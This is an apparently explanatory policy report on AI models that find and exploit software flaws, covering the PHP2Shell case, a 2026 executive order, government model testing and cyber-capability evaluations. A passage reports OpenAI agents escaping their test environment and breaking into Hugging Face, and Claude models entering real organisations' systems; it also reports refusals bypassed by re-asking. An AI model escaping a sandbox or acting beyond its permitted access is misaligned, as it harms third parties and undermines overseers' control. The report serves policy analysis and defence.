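# National security planning for AI models that can find and exploit software flaws

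## How software flaws are found and fixed, and what AI models changed

In 2026 several general-purpose AI models became able to find unknown errors in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Governments responded with plans about which systems to protect first, who gets the strongest models early, how defenders share what they find, what to buy and what to withhold from adversaries. Such a plan, called a playbook, is a set of measures, each with a responsible body and, ideally, a trigger, the event that puts it into effect. Most published playbooks are American, and many build on an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

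A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix, and an n-day is a flaw with a published fix that many users have not installed. Remediation means fixing a flaw or blocking its use, and it includes writing, testing and installing the patch. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time.

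### One flaw, from discovery to repair

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, about 70% of websites use it, counting only those whose server-side language analysts can identify. Two flaws in PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, became public in October 2026. They let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

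OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found the PHP flaws, as Tom's Hardware reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The cause was an old design decision to have PHP jump straight to its clean-up code when it runs out of memory. If PHP is in the middle of building a piece of data, the unfinished data stays in memory and the clean-up code treats it as complete. An attacker can exploit those leftover bytes to run code on the server by sending a request with carefully chosen content.

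*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's upkeep, had found one of the two flaws in 2024 but then stalled for months. Its developers did not see the flaw as urgent and kept debating how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. For two years, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it, even though the maintainers knew about it.

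An outsider who finds a software flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes it only once a fix is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Selected companies downstream of the maker also get advance notice so that they can have protections in place when the patch is released. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, a post by Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, points out that no law enforces this silence, so it depends on everyone who has been told keeping quiet.

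Details of the PHP2Shell flaws became public before the patch came out. On 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' CVE numbers, which are their standard public identifiers, and the range of affected versions. An independent researcher also published a demonstration exploit before the patch. At least one attacker acted earlier than both. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. That attacker had either found the flaws independently or learned of them from someone who knew.

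PHP's maintainers released the patches on 21 October. A patch helps attackers too, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. Mass exploitation began shortly after the release.

Installing the fixes then proved difficult. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had taken effect, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Version numbers can be misleading. Hacktron, a security company, warns in its guide to the flaws, *PHP2Shell*, that the version shown on the command line can differ from the one that answers web requests, and that a repaired package may keep its old version number. Even a correct update has no effect until someone restarts the running processes.

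Many operators had no ordinary update to install. Tom's Hardware put 73% of PHP installations on versions that no longer receive support. For versions 7.4 to 8.1 the maintainers published repairs only for people who build PHP from source, and for 5.4 to 7.3 they published none. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organisations to install the fix or take vulnerable systems offline. Many did the latter, and the disruption reached Wikipedia, parts of the BBC, banks, airlines and government services, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*

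Tom's Hardware blames general complacency more than the flaw itself. That is fair for operators who had let their software go out of date, but less so for those on current versions, who had no fix during the four days when at least one attacker was already trying to exploit the flaw. Attackers needed to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target, which slowed them down, and many administrators quickly stopped their servers from disclosing this information.

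### What became cheap and what stayed slow

Few people used to be able to find a serious flaw in mature software and write a reliable exploit for it. Defenders therefore could not examine most of the code they depended on, and attackers had to choose targets worth an expert's time. Automation removes much of the protection this gave to less valuable targets. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association that the large AI developers support. In his 2026 testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, he argued that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may have escaped skilled attackers because they were not worth the effort.

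Finding flaws was the first step to get easier. Meserole traces the progress: an AI agent found and patched one flaw in the database SQLite in a 2024 competition, researchers at Berkeley used commercial models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that summer. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Meserole argues that this was part of a trend and should have surprised nobody. He is right about the direction, but going from about 20 to thousands in under a year is a very large step for a trend, even allowing for different budgets and ways of counting. His organisation's members also include the companies whose models he was describing.

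Anthropic also described Mythos Preview turning n-days into working exploits, and by November 2026 Google had found attackers doing something similar. Its investigators found a server running cooperating AI agents that, without human direction, compared software before and after a patch, worked out the flaw, wrote the exploit and attacked systems that had not yet updated. The targets were mainly media, education and entertainment sites in France. Human Events' *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* attributes the operation to Russia, but according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Google phát hiện cuộc tấn công hoàn toàn tự động bằng AI*, Google had not attributed it to any group or state. The Báo Hà Tĩnh article also says that AI-written attack code still fails often and tends to leave traffic that defenders can spot.

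The newspaper also cites a count from Tom's Hardware of 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 11 for the year and 8 in 2025. Tom's Hardware links the rise to AI. That seems likely, though one month is little evidence and the count also depends on how hard people are looking.

Checking reported flaws has not sped up as much as finding them. Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, judge how bad it is and get the report to a maintainer who can act on it. Around the time Anthropic announced that its model had found thousands of flaws, contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, and over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Patches can also be delayed by disagreements that faster coding would not resolve, such as the PHP developers' two-year argument about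 compatibility.

Some of the delay in installing patches is justified, because patches can break things. A run of outages hit American services between 11 and 17 November 2026. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes the outages at banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) to a rapid succession of patches for flaws that AI had found. The evidence is mixed. JPMorgan Chase spoke only of a software bug, while Microsoft traced its own problems to a network change that exposed a defect in an earlier fix. Still, an operator who has been through such a week will want to test the next emergency patch before installing it, which takes time.

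This gives attackers an advantage. An attacker needs a flaw, an exploit and a target that has not updated, and AI now helps with the first two. Defenders have to complete every step of fixing a flaw on every machine. AI can also write and test patches, and Meserole expects this to help a good deal, but it helps less when an organisation does not know what software it runs.

### From the first AI-run campaign to GPT-6 Astra

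Governments had some warning in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of the intrusion work, the first reported case of its kind. Anthropic's Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. The company withheld it from general release and gave it to roughly 50 organisations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and a version of it completed a complex simulated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had built as a test. OpenAI also announced a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

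A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, credits these releases with changing the Trump administration's approach to AI, which had been to regulate as little as possible. The order followed on 2 June. On the same day, Anthropic widened access to Mythos to about 200 organisations. In September, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety framework. PHP2Shell came to light the next month, and less than a month later AI found a flaw in Java, which most US government agencies use.

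### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, but the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying in. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, had called Trump that morning with objections from parts of the industry. Trump told reporters that the text might get in the way of America's lead over China. Less than two weeks later, he signed a revised version in private.

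The signed order differed little from the draft. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found two notable changes. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The signed order allows 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the consultation process. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but lost the larger dispute over it.

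An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The text of this one, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four operative parts if one counts the clearinghouse separately from the defence provisions around it:

- Agencies must put the defence of military, classified and civilian government systems first, and help states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, to get better tools.
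- The Treasury must form a clearinghouse, a body that collects and checks reports of flaws and coordinates the fixes.
- Several agencies must build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a scheme for early access. A model that passes the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
- The Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking and fraud.

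The first two parts mostly carried a deadline of 30 days and the third 60. Prosecution has no date.

The scheme is voluntary for AI developers, who choose whether to ask the government about a model and whether to hand it over. Section 3(c) also rules out reading the testing provisions as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause governs only how agencies may read that section, so it does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or the administration from using other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

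The Congressional Research Service also says the voluntary scheme could miss things if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

As a playbook, the order is good at assigning responsibility but weak on triggers for action. Nearly every task has a lead agency and a due date, but the dates are only deadlines for setting things up. No provision requires an action in response to an event such as the mass exploitation of a flaw. The closest is the designation of a covered frontier model, which may never happen if the developer stays out of the scheme.

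### Who does what

Six bodies recur throughout the subject, four American and two British.

| Body | Ordinary work | Part in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Cyber defence of civilian government and critical infrastructure | Issues binding directives to civilian agencies; helps others get tools |
| NSA | Collects signals intelligence and protects classified systems | Its director decides which models count as covered |
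| Treasury | Public finance and the financial system | Leads the clearinghouse |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models, within the Commerce Department | Agreed in May to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| UK AISI | Tests AI models for the British government | Tested GPT-5.5 |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Advises British organisations and issues warnings | Told PHP users to prepare before the patch came out |

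The American division of labour is a little odd. CAISI has the testing agreements, yet the order never mentions it and gives its parent institute only a consulting role. The NSA, an intelligence agency, has the final say on covered models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the public will have no way to learn where the threshold lies or how consistently the NSA applies it.

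Agencies' capacity to do the work may matter more than how responsibilities are divided on paper. CISA has the widest defensive job and lost about a third of its staff after Trump returned to office, as IBTimes UK reported in *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In October the White House left CISA out of a new AI task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The National Cyber Director, a White House official whom agencies must consult on most of the order's tasks, lost his job in November. The Director of National Intelligence was filling in while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaited Senate confirmation, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). By late November CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more in the coming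 months, though in September about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for security clearances.

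## The case for treating AI hacking ability as a national security matter

The playbooks share an argument with four premises: AI models can already carry out serious attacks; rival states and criminals will have equally capable models within months; the same models can help defenders find and fix their weaknesses first; and defenders will adopt them too slowly unless governments help. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a ten-point memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes all four claims in a few pages and mostly takes them as given.

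Each premise affects what a government should do. If models could only succeed in test exercises, there would be no emergency. If adversaries were years behind, defenders could catch up at their own pace. If the models did little to help defenders, the main useful measure would be keeping them away from attackers. And if defenders would adopt the models quickly anyway, governments would have little need to intervene.

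### Whether the models can really attack

UK AISI has some of the best public evidence of AI hacking ability, partly because it does not sell models. In its shorter exercises, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

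A real intrusion takes many such steps in a row. To test this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold needs 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

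AISI's figures for the same model sometimes differ. A later comparison, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, puts Mythos Preview at 68.6% on expert tasks instead of 73%, just behind GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. The drop probably comes from a change in the set of tasks, not from the newer version of the model, which did better than the old one. AISI has described its suite as having 95 tasks and, at another time, 96. For comparisons over time it uses 70 of them, as in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Only 8 of those 70 are expert tasks. With five attempts at each, one extra success raises the average by 2.5 points, so if the sets behind the two figures were about that size, the figures differ by about two successful attempts. Either figure is good enough for policy, but neither shows which of the two models is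 better. The same applies to GPT-5.5's results on The Last Ones, which Digital Watch gives as 2 of 10 and AISI later gave as 3 of 10.

AISI also tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Rosen and Covino write that model performance is doubling every four months, but that overstates what such figures mean, because a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not twice as good at hacking. AISI is also running out of tasks long enough to measure further progress. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each complete nearly all of them.

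The simulated networks, though, had no staff watching for intruders and no detection software, and the tests did not penalize the models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one.

Some other tests use real software with real protections. *ExploitBench* (2026) gives a model a version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with a known flaw in it, and grades how far the model's exploit gets. The grader runs each exploit several times with a different memory layout each time, so an exploit that relies on fixed memory addresses fails. Mythos Preview reached the top grade, the ability to run code of the attacker's choice, in 18 of 41 cases. In 21 cases, it got out of the "cage", a region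 of memory that V8 uses to contain the damage from such flaws. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly got no further than the cage, and several smaller or open models stopped before it. *ExploitGym* (2026), a similar benchmark that also covers ordinary applications and operating-system kernels, reports 157 successes for Mythos Preview. The benchmark's makers ran those tests together with Anthropic.

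Fixes and explanations for known flaws are often public, so a model tested on those flaws may have seen them in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version that uses flaws from June to August 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's figures. Memory probably accounts for some of that gap, though the newer flaws may also be harder. An attacker who could exploit 39% of the newer flaws would still be a serious problem for anyone slow to patch.

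Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI, tested the model in conditions closer to real ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it gave the model goals to achieve on current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest class. It also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database that would let an attacker run commands on the server. Irregular also measured how well the models evaded detection, which the AISI exercises left out. Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

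Irregular's results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating of Astra as "Critical". Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model with that rating can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do the first of these against "many well-protected systems" if it had the right tools and access. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI has some commercial interest in calling its product powerful, but the rating also meant stricter protections on the product, so marketing seems a poor explanation for it.

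Accidents during testing have provided some evidence that AI models can break into real systems, which nobody had set up to be easy targets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems and took thousands of actions, according to Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems.

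In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner went much further, claiming that Mythos Preview had proved able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), repeats this with the word "reportedly" and gives no details of the test, which would matter a great deal. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so someone presumably gave the model a way in, and a model that starts with an insider's access has a far easier job than a foreign intelligence service. "Able to breach" could also mean anything from finding a flaw in a copy of the system to reading live secrets. The claim may be true, but the case for urgent action should not rely on it, since there is enough support without it.

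### How far behind the adversaries are

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure different things. Rosen and Covino compare China's AI sector as a whole with the American frontier, as does *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a companion memo from their institute, IAPS. AISI compares the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with that of closed ones. CSIS estimates when China will have models like Mythos Preview. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), predates Mythos.

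| Source and date | What trails the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Withers, September 2025 | Foreign and open-weight models, in general | "Mere months" |
| AISI, tests through most of 2025 | Open-weight models, on hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Rosen and Covino, spring 2026 | China's AI sector | 7 to 8 months |
| IAPS, spring 2026 | Chinese models, in general | About 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
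| CSIS, after the June order | China, on models like Mythos Preview | From nothing to slightly under a year |

AISI's newer range comes mainly from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. On short exercises, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. IAPS had forecast that adversaries could reach the level of Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos Preview by November 2026, or sooner. The first forecast therefore came true about three months early on short tasks, but not on long ones. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model released in July, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the latest closed models, Aspen Digital reports.

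The main limitation of all these numbers is that they describe how quickly others caught up with models from before the jump of April 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did. A large jump could take longer to copy, or it could be easier to copy once everyone knows it is possible. Chinese companies or agencies may also have better models than the open-weight releases, and outsiders cannot test what they keep private. CSIS's very wide range fairly reflects this uncertainty, but it is little help to someone deciding how fast to act.

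Attackers can also use existing models instead of waiting for a rival model. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for what IAPS says was 80 to 90% of the work. IAPS also describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI in early 2026 to break into nine Mexican government organisations and take hundreds of millions of citizens' records.

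Open-weight models cost less to run, and no company can monitor how people use a downloaded model or cut off a customer. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was also the weakest of them.

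The claim that adversaries will have dangerous hacking tools within months is sound, since some already have them. It is plausible but unproven that adversaries will have a model as capable as Mythos Preview in that time. Plans with a fixed deadline, such as a defensive sprint that must finish by November, depend on this less certain claim.

### Whether the same ability helps defenders

A model that can find flaws in other people's software can also find them in its user's own. Defenders have some natural advantages because they can read their own code, have permission to test their own systems, and greatly outnumber attackers. IAPS adds that models could automate penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's network to show where it is weak. Many organisations cannot afford these tests now, and those that can would be able to run them more often. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's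 early-access programme, has already found thousands of flaws for defenders to fix. CSIS is optimistic about AI in defence but acknowledges that the best results so far come from pilots and controlled settings.

Withers gave three reasons in 2025 why AI might nonetheless favour attackers. The most interesting one is about cost. Older security software was cheap to run, so a defender could apply it everywhere. The most capable AI models need a lot of computing power and do better the longer they run. A defender has to pay to run them across every system it owns, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target.

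AISI's tests partly support this, because Mythos Preview was still improving on the simulated network when it reached the spending limit. The technologist Drew Breunig concluded from those results that to secure a system, its owner must spend more on looking for exploits than attackers will, as reported in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026). That would favour organisations with large security budgets, such as banks, and badly hurt those with small ones, such as water companies. But the rule doesn't account for how much defenders can share. One thorough search of a widely used database, followed by one fix, protects everyone who installs the fix, and the users can split the cost. Attackers can share the flaws they find too, but a flaw that thousands of criminals know about does not stay secret for long. Breunig's rule fits best where an organisation runs software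 that nobody else uses.

Withers's other two reasons concern reliability and speed. A defensive tool that wrongly shuts down a power station causes the harm it was meant to prevent, while an attacker whose tool fails can try another target. Automation could also remove the need for months of planning, which has made sophisticated cyberattacks less useful in war. Withers attributes the fairly small role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly to this planning time. A state that could launch many such attacks on short notice could time them to an invasion. This possibility is the best reason to treat AI hacking ability as a matter of national security as well as crime, and faster patching alone does not address it.

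Some researchers think the discussion pays too much attention to models. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that hacking ability belongs to a system made up of the model, the tools around it and the way people test it. The tools, often called a harness or scaffold, let a model run code, keep notes and check its own results. Riegler and colleagues put a very small model into a pipeline with pattern-matching rules, a hand-made collection of exploits and a program that detects memory errors. The pipeline found all 9 flaws in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the model found no flaws that a crash could confirm and cited the right line of code for only 2.

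That experiment shows how much good tools can do, but the flaws were planted, and rules are easier to write for planted flaws than for unknown ones. Riegler and colleagues also describe a more convincing case, AgentFlow, which used an open-weight model and adjusted the tools automatically. In a week on 192 graphics processors, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a real browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. Aspen Digital adds that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings of Mythos Preview with older Claude models and a good harness.

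The model still matters a lot. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview regularly got past a point where the eight other systems mostly stopped. But if tools can make up much of the difference in finding flaws, attackers can do more with the models they already have, and defenders have less time to prepare before attackers match Mythos Preview. Defenders can also start with commercially available models.

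Safety rules in commercial AI models may block defenders' requests for help. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the safety rules blocked those requests. The investigators used GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

### Whether defenders need government help

Some experienced security people think the alarm is overdone. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, collected their views for the trade publication CyberScoop in September. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about AI doom when businesses should be strengthening their systems. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said companies could manage AI agents by limiting their permissions and monitoring them for odd behaviour. Ciaran Martin,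 former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objected that the warning did not explain how the swarm would work, survive or escape the police.

Much of this addresses a different claim from the one the playbooks make. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, points out that Anthropic's best models need machines that are practically supercomputers, so a model could not copy itself across the internet and run in the wild. This is a good answer to fears of a runaway model, but the need for such machines does not protect a hospital from attackers who rent computing power or work for a state that owns plenty.

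The sceptics' advice to defenders is close to that in the playbooks. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing updates, controlling who has access, configuring systems properly and keeping logs. A small company that did all this would be much safer from the kind of attack AISI simulated.

Many organisations do not install patches promptly, and the case for government help is strongest here. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many feared downtime. The survey came from TXOne Networks, which sells security products for such equipment, but the reasons are familiar. According to Aspen Digital, the median time to completely fix a flaw that CISA lists as under attack has risen from 32 to 43 days.

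Attackers have become faster. IAPS reports that the average time from the publication of a flaw to its first use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. These figures come from a website called Zero Day Clock and cover only flaws that somebody exploited. In 2025, attackers used about 1% of the more than 48,000 newly catalogued flaws. An organisation that fixed those flaws quickly would avoid most of the danger, but working out which ones to fix takes expertise that small organisations often lack.

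None of this proves that government has to provide the help. Small businesses are moving their data to large cloud companies, which secure the servers, and CSIS accepts that this may be reducing their risk. Big software companies also have good reasons to protect their customers. But a water utility cannot move its pumps to the cloud, and volunteers who maintain open-source software have no customers to pay for a security team. After many years, the market still has not supplied these groups with better security.

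It is less clear whether public money would speed up patching. IAPS recommends copying a German programme that pays people to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and CSIS wants Congress to fund repairs in poorer sectors. Both explain well why the money is needed but offer little evidence of how much such programmes have sped up patching. The case for government help is good for utilities, hospitals, local government and open-source projects, but fairly weak for large companies.

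### What each playbook puts first

The main documents agree on most of the argument but begin their recommendations in different places.

| Document | Author and date | First priority | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tipping the Scales* | Withers for CNAS, September 2025 | Strengthen existing cybersecurity policy | AI may come to favour attackers |
| *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* | IAPS, spring 2026 | Build the government's own ability to track what models can do | Officials rely on what developers report |
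| *After Mythos* | Rosen and Covino for IAPS, spring 2026, before the June order | Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | A thief could reproduce American abilities |
| *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* | Kuntz and Williams for CSIS, after the June order | Find and patch flaws with AI, then monitor continuously | China may soon have similar models |
| Paper on the months since Mythos | Aspen Digital, late July 2026 or after | Get AI tools and training to critical infrastructure | Repair lags behind discovery, and restrictions are losing their effect |

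The sharpest disagreement is over what to do first. Rosen and Covino start with protecting the American lead, which makes sense if the lead is large and theft is the quickest way to lose it. Aspen Digital thinks Washington has put too much effort into restricting models and too little into helping people defend against them. It points to Chinese models that anyone can download and that trail American ones by only a few months. The disagreement depends largely on whether those models will catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly as they caught up with its predecessors. If they do, stronger protection for American model weights will gain little time. Helping a water utility patch its systems is useful in either case, which is a good reason to put it first.

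Of IAPS's two memos, the companion deals almost entirely with cyber defence, while *After Mythos* also covers biological risks, the loss of human control over AI and a reserve corps of experts for emergencies. Several of its ten points would be worth considering even if AI models could not hack, so it is a less useful guide to what a cyber agency should do first.

When Withers wrote, models had shown only early signs of being able to carry out a whole attack alone, and he thought AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. His seven priorities include clearer legal liability for developers whose models cause harm, and international norms on who is responsible for automated attacks. The 2026 documents contain very little about either. They focus on what agencies can do within months, and clarifying liability law takes years. But liability would give developers a financial reason to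 be careful, which none of the voluntary schemes does.

CSIS received funding for its report from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and CNAS received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for a lot of work on AI risk. This does not discredit either report, but Google's funding is relevant to CSIS's suggestion that AI and software companies should help write the security standards for what the government buys, since Google sells both AI models and security services.

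## Government testing of AI models before release

Officials have mostly relied on AI companies to tell them what new models can do. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 is the main American attempt to let officials find out directly, before outside customers have the model.

### How section 3 works

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until 1 August 2026 to build the classified test and the voluntary early-access scheme. For a developer who takes part, the text in the Federal Register implies these steps:

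1. While a model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The government tests the model's hacking ability against a threshold. The NSA director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality and intellectual property protect the developer.
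4. The developer and the government work together to choose which partners get the model early.

Under the text, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model. News reports often describe them as ending at public release, which may come later. The text does not cover a developer who plans no partner stage.

The wording also leaves unclear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model passes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects to one official writing and applying the standard with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

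Section 3 does not specify what the government should do with the results. Officials could spend the month using the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, or they could ask the developer for stronger safeguards, though the developer could refuse.

### Testing and licensing

A test only produces information, whereas a licensing requirement makes it illegal to release a product without permission. Some officials wanted licensing, and Lawfare recounts that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for something like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Section 3(c) rules out using the testing provisions to require licences.

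In practice the line has been less clear. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the two months after the order as an informal process in which the government applied pressure and developers probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. During that time, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's strongest models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before releasing it widely.

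A law could also make testing compulsory without requiring a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to test every frontier model but could not block one, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. It concluded that such a rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. That is right, but CAISI would see every model even if it tested slowly, which the voluntary scheme does not guarantee.

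### Why a threshold is hard to set

Suppose the NSA covered any model that could complete AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, in at least half of its attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10. Its true success rate, the share it would complete over a very large number of attempts, could be well above or below 30%. The Wilson method, a standard way of estimating this range, keeps every possible true rate p that satisfies

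|0.3 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 10)

Using 1.96 gives a range that contains the true rate about 95% of the time. Here the range is 11% to 60%. For the newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, it is 31% to 83%. Both ranges include 50%, so ten attempts were too few to determine whether either version had crossed the threshold.

Statistical noise is the easiest of the problems to fix, because more attempts would reduce it at little expense. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range of plausible success rates narrows to between 22% and 40%. AISI's full runs with Claude Opus models cost about $85 each, so 100 would cost about $8,500, and a government could easily afford to test a model several times as expensive.

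Deciding what success rate should count as dangerous is harder, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fall below a 50% threshold, and it would fail all ten attempts in a test about 60% of the time. But an attacker who ran it 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once, provided the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures.

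Some targets are more likely than others to notice an attack. AISI's test networks had no defenders, so its scores are a better measure of the danger to a small water utility than to a bank with a security team. A single threshold cannot represent the danger to both. The government is well placed to test models against copies of real, monitored networks because it can keep the details classified.

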